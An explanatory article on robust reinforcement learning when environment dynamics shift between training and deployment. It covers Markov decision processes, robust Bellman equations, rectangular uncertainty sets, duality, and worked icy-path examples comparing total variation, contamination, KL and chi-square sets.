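# Robust reinforcement learning when the environment's dynamics change between training and deployment

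## What is a transition-kernel shift between training and deployment?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers often train the agent in one environment and deploy it in another. The training environment is usually a simulator, where a fall does no damage and years of practice fit into hours. Even if the situations and available actions are the same in both environments, the same action may have different results. For example, a step that keeps a robot upright in the simulator may make it slip on a wet floor. Researchers call this a shift in the transition kernel, which is the rule for what happens next after a given action in a given situation. Robust reinforcement learning aims to train agents that still perform well after such a shift.

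### States, actions and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes the usual model, the Markov decision process (MDP), as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives the environment's state s and picks an action a. The environment then returns a numerical reward r and a new state s′. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of picking action a in state s. The transition kernel P(s′|s,a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ after the agent takes action a in state s.

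"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. Designers rarely meet this requirement in full. If they leave the floor's temperature out of the state, its effect on grip becomes part of the kernel, so a cold day looks like a different kernel.

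The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the closer γ is to 1, the more weight later rewards get. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. Tasks that end, such as a single trip, can set γ = 1, which means no discounting.

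The value function V^π(s) is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows policy π. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may come next:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) ]

In words, a state is worth the reward expected now plus the discounted worth of wherever the agent lands. For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions takes the place of the average over actions:

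V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

The kernel P appears in both equations, so changing it changes the values and sometimes changes which action attains the maximum. A policy that has finished training still picks the action that attained the maximum under the old P.

### Same state, same action, different odds

A policy trains in the source environment, and people use it in the target environment. Awad, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information*, model the two as MDPs with the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor but different transition kernels. A kernel shift means that, for at least one state and action, the distribution over next states differs between the source and the target.

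Other things can change too. In an observation shift, the world behaves as before, but the sensors report it wrongly. An action shift alters the command on its way to the motors, so the robot executes a different action from the one the policy chose. A reward shift changes the score for the same events, and a shift in starting states changes only where the agent begins. In *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark for robust methods, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a kernel shift from an action shift by defining it as a changed response to the same state and the same *executed* action.

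### The icy path

A small example makes the definition concrete. A delivery robot stands at a fork. The short path crosses ice and the long path is dry. Reaching the goal over the ice is worth 10, finishing the long dry path is worth 6 because it takes more time, and falling is worth −50. The robot decides once, so γ plays no part. If it slips with probability p, and every slip is a fall, the icy path is worth

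10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p

| Slip probability | Icy path | Dry path | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (source) | 7 | 6 | icy |
| 1/15 ≈ 0.067 | 6 | 6 | either |
| 0.10 (target) | 4 | 6 | dry |

In the source, the robot correctly learns to take the ice. In the target, the same policy earns 4 on average, while another policy would earn 6. Only five percentage points of probability have moved from "arrives" to "falls", but the returns for those outcomes differ by 60 points, so the shift lowers the policy's average return by 3 points.

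The effect does not depend on these particular numbers. Goyal and Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) notes that the best policy for the assumed probabilities can be highly sensitive to small errors in them. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) opens with a similar example, in which going left is optimal in the assumed model but does worse in a nearby model than choosing left or right by coin toss. The icy path also does worse than a coin toss in the target, where it earns 4 and the coin toss earns an average of (4 + 6)/2 = 5.

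The size of the shift is distinct from the damage it does. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of transfer from simulators to real robots, defines the dynamics gap as the average divergence between the simulated and real kernels over the states and actions that occur in reality. It defines the performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in the simulator and in the real world. For the robot on the ice, the kernels differ by 0.05 in total variation (a measure of how much probability has to move), and the performance gap is 3. For a robot that always takes the dry path, both gaps are zero because it never meets the ice.

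But a performance gap of zero doesn't prove that a policy is good. Suppose the simulator had overestimated the slip probability as 0.10 when it was really 0.05. The robot would take the dry path and earn 6 in both training and deployment, without discovering that it could have earned 7 in deployment.

### Delays and noisy actions as kernel shifts

Whether a change counts as a kernel shift or a related kind of shift depends partly on what the designer treats as part of the environment. Sutton and Barto advise including a robot's motors and linkages, since the agent cannot change them at will. The action is then the command sent to the motor, and a weak motor causes a kernel shift because it changes the probabilities of the next states that follow a given command. If the designer instead defines the action as the force the motor delivers, the same weak motor causes an action shift.

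Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) work this out for noisy actions in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. Suppose that with probability α another action replaces the one the policy chose. The policy then faces the kernel (1 − α)P + αP′, where P′ is the kernel under the replacement actions, and the expected reward is mixed in the same way. For example, if a steering fault sends the robot onto the ice one time in ten when it chooses the dry path, that choice ends in a fall with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 in the source environment, compared with zero without the fault.

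Delays take a little more work. An agent that sees the world Δ steps late does not know the present state, and the Markov property fails. The standard repair, which Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, set out, is to enlarge the state so that it holds the last state observed and all the actions taken since:

xₜ = (sₜ₋Δ, aₜ₋Δ, …, aₜ₋₁)

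At each step, the old state advances one transition under P, the oldest action drops off the list, and the newest joins it. The result is an ordinary MDP with its own kernel, and its optimal policy is also optimal for the delayed problem. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) gives the corresponding construction for actions that wait in a queue before they take effect.

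If the list of recent actions is long enough to cover the longest delay, source and target share one state space, and a change of delay becomes a change of kernel (and of expected reward, as with noisy actions). However, the enlarged state space can be big. Ten states and four actions with a delay of five steps make 10 × 4⁵ = 10,240 enlarged states. The policy must also take the list as an input, which a policy trained in a delay-free simulator normally does not. This is one practical reason for Chen and colleagues to test latency as a separate category.

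### Where the shifts come from

Simulators simplify physics to run fast. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most treat bodies as perfectly rigid and contacts as single points, while real materials deform and real friction varies with speed. For a robot hand, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) traces the mismatch to idealised motors, simplified surface meshes and missing material properties such as stiffness. How much the mismatch matters depends on the task. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) writes that robots have learned to walk in simulation and carried the skill over to hardware unchanged. A robotics executive told Lee's colleague that walking is easier because "the floor doesn't do anything". When a robot hammers a nail, small errors in the forces between hand and hammer can ruin the technique.

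Training selects for high scores in simulation, so it pushes the policy toward states where these errors inflate the score. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can excel in simulation simply by exploiting such errors. A simulator that is accurate on average may therefore be inaccurate in the very states the trained policy visits.

Where no simulator exists, researchers often estimate the kernel by counting past events, and the counts may be small. For *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built an MDP of sepsis treatment from the records of about 17,000 patients. It has 716 states and 25 combinations of drug doses, giving 17,900 state–action pairs, and in many states doctors had tried some of the actions too rarely for a usable estimate. When an action had occurred fewer than 20 times in a state, the researchers gave it the average outcome of the better-documented actions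 in that state. They offer the model as a benchmark for algorithms and warn against using it to guide medical practice.

Even 20 observations can give a misleading estimate. If the true probability of slipping on ice is 0.10, a robot that crosses it 20 times has a 39% chance of slipping at most once. It would then estimate the probability at 0.05 or less and choose the ice. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) addresses this kind of error with a method that keeps an interval for each probability instead of a single number, and narrows it as data come in.

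A kernel that was accurate at first can also become inaccurate as the machine changes. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) trained controllers for a four-legged robot on healthy motors and tested them on degraded ones. Two plain neural-network controllers had survival rates of 0.69 and 0.57. When the same two designs were trained on degraded motors and tested on healthy ones, both scored 1.00, so the direction of a shift can matter as much as its size. Added load has similar effects. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) placed 5 kg on a robot's back while it was walking. Under the policy that could not adapt, the robot typically lost its balance and fell soon afterwards.

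Sometimes the machine works properly but its operating conditions change. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that trains in the real world and still encounters changes in traction, tyre pressure, humidity and road surface. Here the source is last month's conditions and the target is today's. Many such shifts arise because the state omits variables that affect the dynamics. A policy that took tyre pressure as an input and had trained at many pressures would face the same kernel in training and deployment.

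The last cause is other agents. In a board game, the next state a player faces is the position after the opponent replies, so the opponent's strategy is part of the kernel, and a new opponent changes it. DeepMind's AlphaZero trained at Go, chess and shogi by playing millions of games against itself, and Lee notes that its skill carried over well to human opponents. The rules stayed the same when the kernel changed, and play that works against a very strong opponent tends to work against weaker ones. Transfer is less assured for robots that work around people. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators usually reduce humans to fixed motion patterns and basic reactions. Real people's actions also aren't limited by the rules of a game.

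### Three responses

One response is to choose the policy with the highest worst-case return over a set of kernels that the target might have, called the uncertainty set. If the designer allows any slip probability up to 0.10, the worst-case return is 4 on the icy path and 6 on the dry path, so the robot takes the dry path. As long as the target's kernel lies in the set, the return cannot fall below the computed worst case. But Awad and colleagues stress that a set large enough to cover a distant target can make the policy so pessimistic that it does badly there too. Even in this small example, the dry path returns one point less than the icy path when the ice is no worse than in the source.

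Domain randomisation trains the policy in many simulators, whose physical parameters are drawn at random from a range set by the designer. The policy is then trained for good average performance, which can lead to a different choice from the same range. If the slip probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.10, its mean is 0.05, the icy path is worth 7 on average, and the robot still takes the icy path. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a narrow range may exclude the target environment, while widening it may make the policy overly cautious.

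The third response is to learn from target data. Dai and colleagues collected a limited batch of movements from a real two-legged robot under conditions that included a payload of up to 80% of its own weight and an oiled floor. They used the data to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics, then continued training the policy inside that model without further real-world trials. Awad and colleagues estimate the target's kernel from a few samples and what they know about its relation to the source. They still use an uncertainty set to guard against error, but centre it on that estimate so it can be smaller. Both methods require data from the target itself. For the robot at the fork, twenty trial crossings of the target's ice would result in two falls on average, at −50 each.

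## How does robust RL turn an unknown shift into a worst-case problem?

A designer who cannot tell how the target will differ from the source can look for the policy with the best worst case over an uncertainty set, written 𝒰 here. Putting this set in place of the single kernel turns an MDP into a robust MDP, and the task is then to solve

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒰} E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The expectation is over trajectories generated by the policy π under the kernel P. The inner minimum is the policy's robust value, its expected return under the worst kernel in the set. The outer maximum selects the policy with the highest robust value.

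Researchers often describe this as a game in which the designer chooses a policy and an imagined opponent, called nature, then picks the kernel in the set that hurts that policy most. This is useful even if the real environment isn't hostile, because a policy that earns 6 under the worst kernel in the set earns at least 6 under any other kernel in the set.

The formulation goes back at least to *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973), which gave algorithms for this max-min problem and for an optimistic max-max version. Most of the theory in use today dates from the early 2000s, when it was developed independently by Nilim and El Ghaoui (*Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, 2003) and Iyengar (*Robust dynamic programming*, 2002; journal version 2005).

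### Splitting one large minimum into many small ones

The max-min problem can be very hard to solve. Grand-Clément (2026) shows in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, for an arbitrary uncertainty set, even finding the robust value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. In the proof, only one state gives a reward, so the worst-case dynamics keep the agent away from it for as long as possible. The uncertainty set ties the states together by requiring the probabilities of entering each state to add up to one. The worst case is then a tour that visits every state exactly once, if one exists, and deciding whether a network has such a tour is a classic NP-hard problem.

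The problem is difficult because nature's choice of dynamics at one state can restrict its choice at another, so the standard theory assumes that these choices are independent across states and actions. Let 𝒰(s,a) be the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state s. The uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if it contains every combination formed by picking one distribution from each 𝒰(s,a). The name comes from the rectangle, in which any horizontal position can be paired with any vertical one.

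With this assumption, we can derive the robust Bellman equation in three steps. V*(s) denotes the highest robust value that any policy can achieve from state s.

1. Separate the first transition from the rest. Nature's choice of the first next-state distribution does not restrict its later choices, so it can minimise the later return on its own, from whichever state comes next.
2. The problem from the next state s′ onwards has the same form as the original one, so its worst-case worth is V*(s′).
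3. Separate the actions. If the policy mixes several actions, nature can pick the worst distribution for each of them independently. The policy's worst case is then the average of the actions' worst cases. An average never exceeds its largest term, so the policy loses nothing by always taking the best single action.

The result is the robust Bellman equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ min_{p ∈ 𝒰(s,a)} Σₛ′ p(s′) V*(s′) ]

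It differs from the ordinary equation only in the minimum inside the brackets. Steps 1 and 3 use rectangularity to replace a single minimum over whole kernels with a separate minimum for each state and action. The sepsis model described earlier has 17,900 state–action pairs. If each had two candidate distributions, the set would contain 2¹⁷⁹⁰⁰ kernels, but one pass through the equation would examine only 35,800 distributions.

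The equation can hold without rectangularity for particular rewards. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) gives an example in which one unknown number p determines the risk of two actions. Both risks rise with p, so the same p is the worst case for both. Grand-Clément proves that for the equation to hold for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors, the uncertainty set must be (s,a)-rectangular, or become so once all mixtures of its kernels are added.

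Rectangularity can let nature make choices that make no sense in the real problem. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its exact colour. The same number of blue balls determines the probabilities at both steps, but under rectangularity nature can choose a different number for each. If it chooses no blue balls at the first step, the ball has a 1/3 chance of not being green. If it then chooses 60 at the second, a ball that isn't green has a 1/3 chance of being red. The chance of drawing red is then 1/9, although a third of the balls are known to be red. Robots face the same problem when a single cause, such as the temperature, affects many states. Weaker forms of rectangularity remove some of this freedom.

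### Robust value iteration

The robust Bellman equation has V* on both sides, so it does not give the answer directly. The usual method is to start with a guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly:

1. Assign every state a starting value, such as 0.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in 𝒰(s,a) that gives the lowest average value over next states.
3. Multiply that average by γ and add the reward r(s,a).
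4. Give each state the largest of these results over its actions.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 until no state's value changes by more than a small threshold. Iyengar uses (1 − γ)ε/4γ, which ensures that the final policy is within ε of the best.
6. In each state, choose the action that gave the largest result.

One update of a state, steps 2–4, is called a backup. For the robot at the fork, let the uncertainty set contain two kernels, with slip probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10. The trip ends after one choice, so the outcomes are end states with known values: 10 for arriving over the ice, 6 for arriving by the dry path and −50 for falling. There is no discounting. The backup at the fork is:

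- Icy path: min(0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50, 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 50) = min(7, 4) = 4
- Dry path: min(6, 6) = 6
- Value of the fork: max(4, 6) = 6

The robust policy takes the dry path, which has a robust value of 6. Ordinary value iteration with the source kernel would assign 7 to the ice and 6 to the dry path, so the resulting policy would take the ice.

Suppose the robot starts a new delivery after every trip, even after a fall, with γ = 0.9 between trips. Each backup then adds 0.9V to both options, where V is the fork's previous value, so the new value is 6 + 0.9V. Starting from V = 0, repeated backups give 6, 11.4, 16.26 and so on, approaching 60. The error shrinks by a tenth each round, from 60 to 54, 48.6 and 43.74, and is below 0.1 after 61 rounds.

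This steady shrinking happens in every discounted problem. Suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most d in any state. Their averages under any given distribution then also differ by at most d. The same is true of their minimum averages. Under the distribution that is worst for W, the average of V is at most d above W's minimum, and V's minimum cannot be higher than that average. Swapping V and W gives the same bound in the other direction. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γd. An update with this property is called a contraction. Since the update leaves V* unchanged, each round shrinks the guess's largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

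The contraction argument does not rely on rectangularity. As Grand-Clément points out, the iteration also converges for non-rectangular sets, but convergence does not guarantee that the limit is the best robust value.

### Does it matter who moves first?

In the max-min problem, nature sees the policy before it picks a kernel. If nature had to pick first, the agent could choose the best reply to the kernel, and the problem would become min_P max_π. Moving second can never hurt, so the agent does at least as well in this version. For the robot at the fork, the two orders give the same result:

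| | Slip 0.05 | Slip 0.10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy path | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Dry path | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Best reply to the kernel | 7 (icy) | 6 (dry) | |

The result is 6 whether the robot or nature moves first. Moving first, the robot picks the row with the highest worst case, and nature picks the column where the robot's best reply earns the least. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that both orders always give the same value in their robust problem, a property called duality, and that the value is also the same if the players take turns. Their journal version, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005), states the result for sets that need not be convex, meaning they need not contain every mixture of their members. It therefore covers the robot's set, which contains two kernels and no mixtures of them.

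Rectangularity lets nature fix a kernel in advance and still hold the agent to V*. For each state and action, nature chooses the distribution that gives the lowest average of V*. Under rectangularity, the kernel formed by these distributions belongs to the uncertainty set. V* satisfies the ordinary Bellman optimality equation for the MDP with this kernel, so no policy can achieve a higher expected return than V* in that MDP.

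Duality can fail when the outcomes of two actions depend on the same unknown number. In another of Li and Shapiro's examples, going left leads to a bad state with probability p and going right with probability 1 − p, where p is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4. If the agent moves first, its best choice is to toss a coin, and it reaches the bad state half the time whatever p is. If nature moves first, the agent sees p, takes the safer side and reaches the bad state with probability at most 1/4.

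### The computing cost

Nilim and El Ghaoui claim that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". For a problem with n states, m actions and N steps, they count about nmN operations for the ordinary method, and on the order of nmN log(N/ε) for a robust policy within ε of the best. In the discounted infinite-horizon case, the count rises from nm log(1/ε) to nm (log(1/ε))². (All these figures leave out a factor of n for the sum over next states, which both methods need.)

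Nilim and El Ghaoui find the small minimum by repeatedly halving an interval, which adds the extra logarithm. For 100 steps and an ε of 0.01, log₂(N/ε) is about 13, so the overhead is modest. These figures apply to sets defined by a statistical distance from observed frequencies. If the set instead lists K candidate distributions for each state and action, the computation grows by a factor of K. They warn that sets with arbitrary linear constraints can require much more computation.

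Iyengar timed robust and ordinary value iteration on random problems with ten actions and a discount factor γ of 0.9. With 500 states, both needed slightly more than 150 rounds, which fits the theory that both contract at rate γ. The robust version took 8.8 seconds and the ordinary one 4.7. With 2,000 states, they took 650 and 136 seconds, almost a fivefold difference. Iyengar calls the results preliminary and the code not yet optimised, so the exact ratios mean little. The results do suggest that the extra computing time is noticeable in practice, even where it is small in theory.

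### Can the kernel change during deployment?

Step 1 of the derivation lets nature choose a new distribution each time the agent returns to the same state and action. This gives nature too much freedom in many applications, where the unknown kernel is fixed. For example, a simulator with the wrong friction differs from the real floor in the same way every day. Nilim and El Ghaoui note that a fixed kernel is easier to estimate from data, but that the resulting game seems hard to solve. They therefore solve the time-varying version. Because nature has more options in that version, its solution may underestimate but never overestimate the policy's return against a fixed kernel.

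In the discounted infinite-horizon case, they proved that this estimate is exact, meaning that the best robust value is the same whether nature's kernel is fixed or varies. Iyengar proved a related result for each policy that always acts the same way in the same state. Against such a policy, nature faces an ordinary MDP in which it picks distributions to minimise the agent's return. An ordinary discounted MDP always has a best strategy that does not change over time, so nature cannot lower the return further by varying its choice.

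With a finite horizon, fixing the kernel and letting it vary over time can give different worst cases, because nature's best choice may depend on how much time is left. Suppose a robot has to wait beside an icy slope for two steps. At each step, it either stays put or slides into a ditch, and climbing out to safety takes one step. It loses 5 points if it is in the ditch at the end. If nature must fix one of these outcomes for both steps, the robot loses nothing, because it either never slides or slides on the first step and climbs out on the second. If nature can vary the kernel, it can keep the robot in place on the first step and send it into the ditch on the second, so the robot loses 5 points. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that when later rewards are discounted, the gap between the two versions shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

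If the kernel is fixed, an agent that remembers what happened could work out which kernel it faces and adapt. Iyengar wrote that policies that never change are not optimal against a fixed nature, and the published version of *Robust dynamic programming*, as quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), calls finding the best policy for that case NP-hard. For the worst-case objective with an (s,a)-rectangular set, however, Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the robust Bellman equation holds for all nine pairings of agent and nature in which each can use the full history, only the current state and time, or only the current state. An unchanging policy is therefore optimal in the worst case, even when the kernel is fixed and the agent could remember everything.

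The robot that makes repeated deliveries shows why memory does not help. Suppose its slip probability is fixed at either 0.05 or 0.10. It could cross the ice a few times to find out which. If the probability is 0.10, each test crossing scores 2 points less on average than the dry path, so testing lowers the worst case. If the probability is 0.05, what the robot learns could earn it an extra point on every later trip, but the worst-case objective does not count that gain.

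Learning does help for some sets that are not (s,a)-rectangular. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to no reward, after which the agent returns to the start. The agent does not know which action leads to the reward. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory chooses at random each time and earns 2.37. A policy that chooses at random once and then always takes the action that leads to the reward earns 4.29. If the designer enlarges the set to make it (s,a)-rectangular, nature can make both actions lead to no reward, and the robust value falls to 0.

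### Does nature choose in advance or in reply?

There is a separate question of when nature makes its choice. Li and Shapiro distinguish a static formulation, in which nature picks the kernels for all time steps before the process starts, from a game formulation, in which it picks at each step after seeing the current state. (Iyengar uses "static" in a different sense, for a kernel that stays fixed over time.)

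Suppose roadworks send the robot to an icy bridge or a frozen pond with equal probability. On cold days it slips with probability 0.10 on the bridge and 0.05 on the pond, and on mild days these probabilities are swapped. The payoffs are the same as for the icy path. In the static formulation, nature picks the weather before the robot is sent to either place. The average slip probability is 0.075 in either weather, so the expected return is 10 − 60 × 0.075 = 5.5. In the game, nature picks the worse weather for the robot's location after the robot is sent there, so the slip probability is always 0.10 and the expected return is 4.

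The two formulations agree if, for every policy, nature has one kernel that is worst in every state. Li and Shapiro show that this holds for (s,a)-rectangular sets. In the example, a rectangular set would include a kernel with a slip probability of 0.10 in both places. Nature could pick it in advance, so both formulations would give 4.

These equivalences are useful because designers rarely know what kind of shift they face. Wang and colleagues suggest modelling nature as fixed when the target is an MDP with different probabilities. If the target contains hidden variables, its behaviour may seem to depend on the past, and a nature that reacts to history is a better model. With an (s,a)-rectangular set and discounted rewards, the same policy is optimal in both cases.

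### What the guarantee covers

Let π* be the policy that robust value iteration finds, assuming it has solved the equation exactly. If the target's kernel lies in the uncertainty set, then

expected return of π* in the target ≥ robust value of π*

The guarantee holds because the robust value is the minimum over the set, and the target's kernel is in the set. The rewards, discount factor and starting state must also be the same as in the computation. The guarantee applies to the average return, not to each trip. If the dry path were closed, the robot would have to cross the ice. Its robust value would be 4, but at a slip probability of 0.10, one trip in ten would still end in a fall.

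In practice, nobody can be sure that the target's kernel lies in the set. When the set comes from data, the guarantee holds only with some probability. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's earlier paper, also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), builds the set as a confidence region that contains the true kernel with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The policy then reaches its robust value with at least that probability, since it can also do so when the set misses the true kernel. For example, a slip probability of 0.12 lies outside the robot's set, but the robot still earns 6 because it takes the dry path.

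Some early experiments measured how much reward an agent gives up for a worst-case guarantee. Iyengar simulated problems with 100 or 200 states in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or pay to continue. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one under the estimated kernel, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. Nilim and El Ghaoui report a much better worst-case travel time in a path-planning problem, even with only a crude guess at the amount of uncertainty. In Iyengar's experiments, the worst-case kernels came from the same set used to compute the robust policy, so the results give little evidence of how the policy would perform in a target environment outside that set.

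The worst-case guarantee covers only the dynamics in the uncertainty set. The robot's set includes two slip probabilities for the ice but treats the dry path as perfectly safe. If a burst pipe floods the dry path and the robot falls there one time in ten, its expected return is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 50 = 0.4, far below the guaranteed 6. Crossing the ice would have earned at least 4 on average, but the robot avoids it because the designer included only the ice's dangers in the set.

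## Which uncertainty sets are used, and what does each assume?

Designers rarely build an uncertainty set by listing kernels one by one. Most start from the nominal kernel P0, usually the source's kernel or an estimate of it, and admit every distribution within a radius ρ of it:

𝒰(s,a) = { P : D(P, P0(·|s,a)) ≤ ρ }

D measures how far apart two distributions over next states are. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare four common choices: total variation, chi-square, Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein. The robust Bellman equation needs only one number from each set, the lowest average of the next-state values:

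W = min_{P ∈ 𝒰(s,a)} Σₛ′ P(s′) V(s′)

For each of the four distances, this search over distributions on S states can be replaced by its dual, a search over a single number that gives the same answer.

For the robot at the fork, the three end states are again worth 10, 6 and −50. In each comparison below, the radius is just large enough for nature to raise the slip probability on the ice from 0.05 to 0.10, so the icy path is always worth 4. The robot's choice then depends on how much chance of falling the same set allows on the dry path, where P0 gives none.

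### Total variation and contamination

The total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move, is half the sum of |P(s′) − P0(s′)| over all next states. Nature's best move is simple. It takes a probability of ρ away from the most valuable next states and gives it to the worst one. The dual formula, with E₀ for the average under P0, is

W = max_α { E₀[min(V, α)] − ρ(α − min V) }

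where α is at least the lowest value. At the best α, nature has removed the probability of every next state worth more than α.

With a radius of 0.05, the icy path is worth 7 − 0.05 × 60 = 4 and the dry path is worth 6 − 0.05 × 56 = 3.2, so the robot takes the icy path. The set contains a kernel under which one dry trip in twenty ends in a fall, although the robot has never fallen on the dry path in the source.

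A total variation ball can include transitions that never occur in the source environment. This is useful if such transitions may occur in the target, as when a pipe bursts, but it also allows physically impossible ones. In a large building, for example, the robot could move in one step from the front door to the bottom of a distant stairwell.

R-contamination has a similar effect. Its set contains the mixtures

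(1 − ρ)P0 + ρq

where q can be any distribution. (The R in the name is the radius, ρ here.) With probability ρ nature chooses the next state freely, and otherwise P0 applies. The worst case needs no search:

W = (1 − ρ)E₀[V] + ρ min V

At ρ = 1/19 ≈ 0.053, the icy path is worth 4 and the dry path 3.05, so the robot again takes the icy path. This set suits problems where the robot occasionally loses control of its actions, such as when a passer-by shoves it or it has a brief control fault.

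Wang and Zou, in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use the contamination set because an agent can learn with it from a single stream of experience. Each update needs only the observed next state and the worst value in the agent's current table, so the agent never has to estimate P0. Wang and Zou also note that the contamination set lies inside the total variation ball of the same radius. A larger set can lower the worst-case value but not raise it, so the total variation set is at least as conservative, though they call it the less conservative of the two. At ρ = 0.05, for example, the icy path's worst-case value is 4.15 under contamination and 4 under total variation.

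Contamination is also of limited use when ρ is the same everywhere, because the term ρ min V is then the same for every state and action and cannot affect which action is best. The rest is an ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor γ(1 − ρ) instead of γ. In an infinite-horizon discounted problem, the robust policy is therefore the one an ordinary planner would choose if it gave less weight to future rewards. At the fork, where the robot decides only once, no radius below 1 makes it prefer the dry path.

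### Kullback–Leibler and chi-square

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities by their ratio:

D(P‖P0) = Σₛ′ P(s′) log( P(s′)/P0(s′) )

If the slip probability is 0.10 instead of 0.05, the KL divergence is 0.1 log 2 + 0.9 log(0.9/0.95) ≈ 0.0207 (with natural logarithms). On the dry path, P0 gives falling a probability of zero, so any P that allows a fall has infinite divergence and is outside the set for every finite radius. With ρ = 0.0207, the icy path is worth 4 and the dry path keeps its full value of 6, so the robot takes the dry path. The total variation ball also allows a slip probability of up to 0.10 on the ice, but with that set the robot takes the icy path.

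The dual formula is

W = max_{λ>0} { −λ log E₀[exp(−V/λ)] − λρ }

The worst distribution multiplies each P0(s′) by exp(−V(s′)/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one, which shifts probability from good next states to bad ones. In the ice example, the best λ is about 80.3, so the odds of falling grow by a factor of exp(60/80.3) ≈ 2.11, from 1:19 to 1:9, and the formula gives 5.66 − 1.66 = 4. The interval-halving method mentioned earlier finds λ.

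KL sets allow large relative increases in the probability of events that are rare but possible under the source model. Suppose the source gives the dry path a 0.001 probability of a fall. At the same radius, the set allows that probability to rise to about 0.0127, nearly thirteen times as high, while the probability of a fall on the ice can only double. In that worst case, the dry path is worth about 5.3.

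Beyond a certain radius, increasing ρ further changes nothing. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) shows that once ρ reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel P0, the worst-case kernel puts all the probability on the worst next state that P0 allows. The robust problem is then to find the policy whose worst possible path has the highest return. In the ice example, this happens at log 20 ≈ 3, when a fall on the ice becomes certain and the dry path is still worth 6.

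The chi-square distance, Σₛ′ (P(s′) − P0(s′))²/P0(s′), also excludes next states that P0 excludes. Iyengar derived the worst case

W = max_{μ≥0} { E₀[V − μ] − √(ρ Var₀[V − μ]) }

where μ is a list of reductions, one for each next state. They matter only when nature would otherwise push a probability below zero. When μ is zero, the worst case is the mean minus √ρ standard deviations. On the ice the mean is 7 and the variance 171, so a radius of 1/19 gives 7 − √9 = 4. The dry path has no variance and keeps its 6.

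The support of a transition kernel is the set of next states to which it gives positive probability. An uncertainty set is support-preserving if every next state with zero probability under P0 also has zero probability under all the kernels in the set. Such sets suit a target in which familiar events become more or less frequent, such as more slips on the same ice. They give no protection against a support shift, in which the target reaches states that the source never reaches. Even a very large KL ball around P0 excludes the burst pipe. A designer concerned about such an event can use a support-changing set, such as a total variation ball, or give the event a small probability in P0.

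Replacing a KL ball with a total variation ball that contains it can greatly lower worst-case values. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so a total variation ball of radius 0.102 contains the whole KL ball of radius 0.0207. With the larger set, the icy path's worst-case value drops from 4 to 0.9 and the dry path's from 6 to 0.3.

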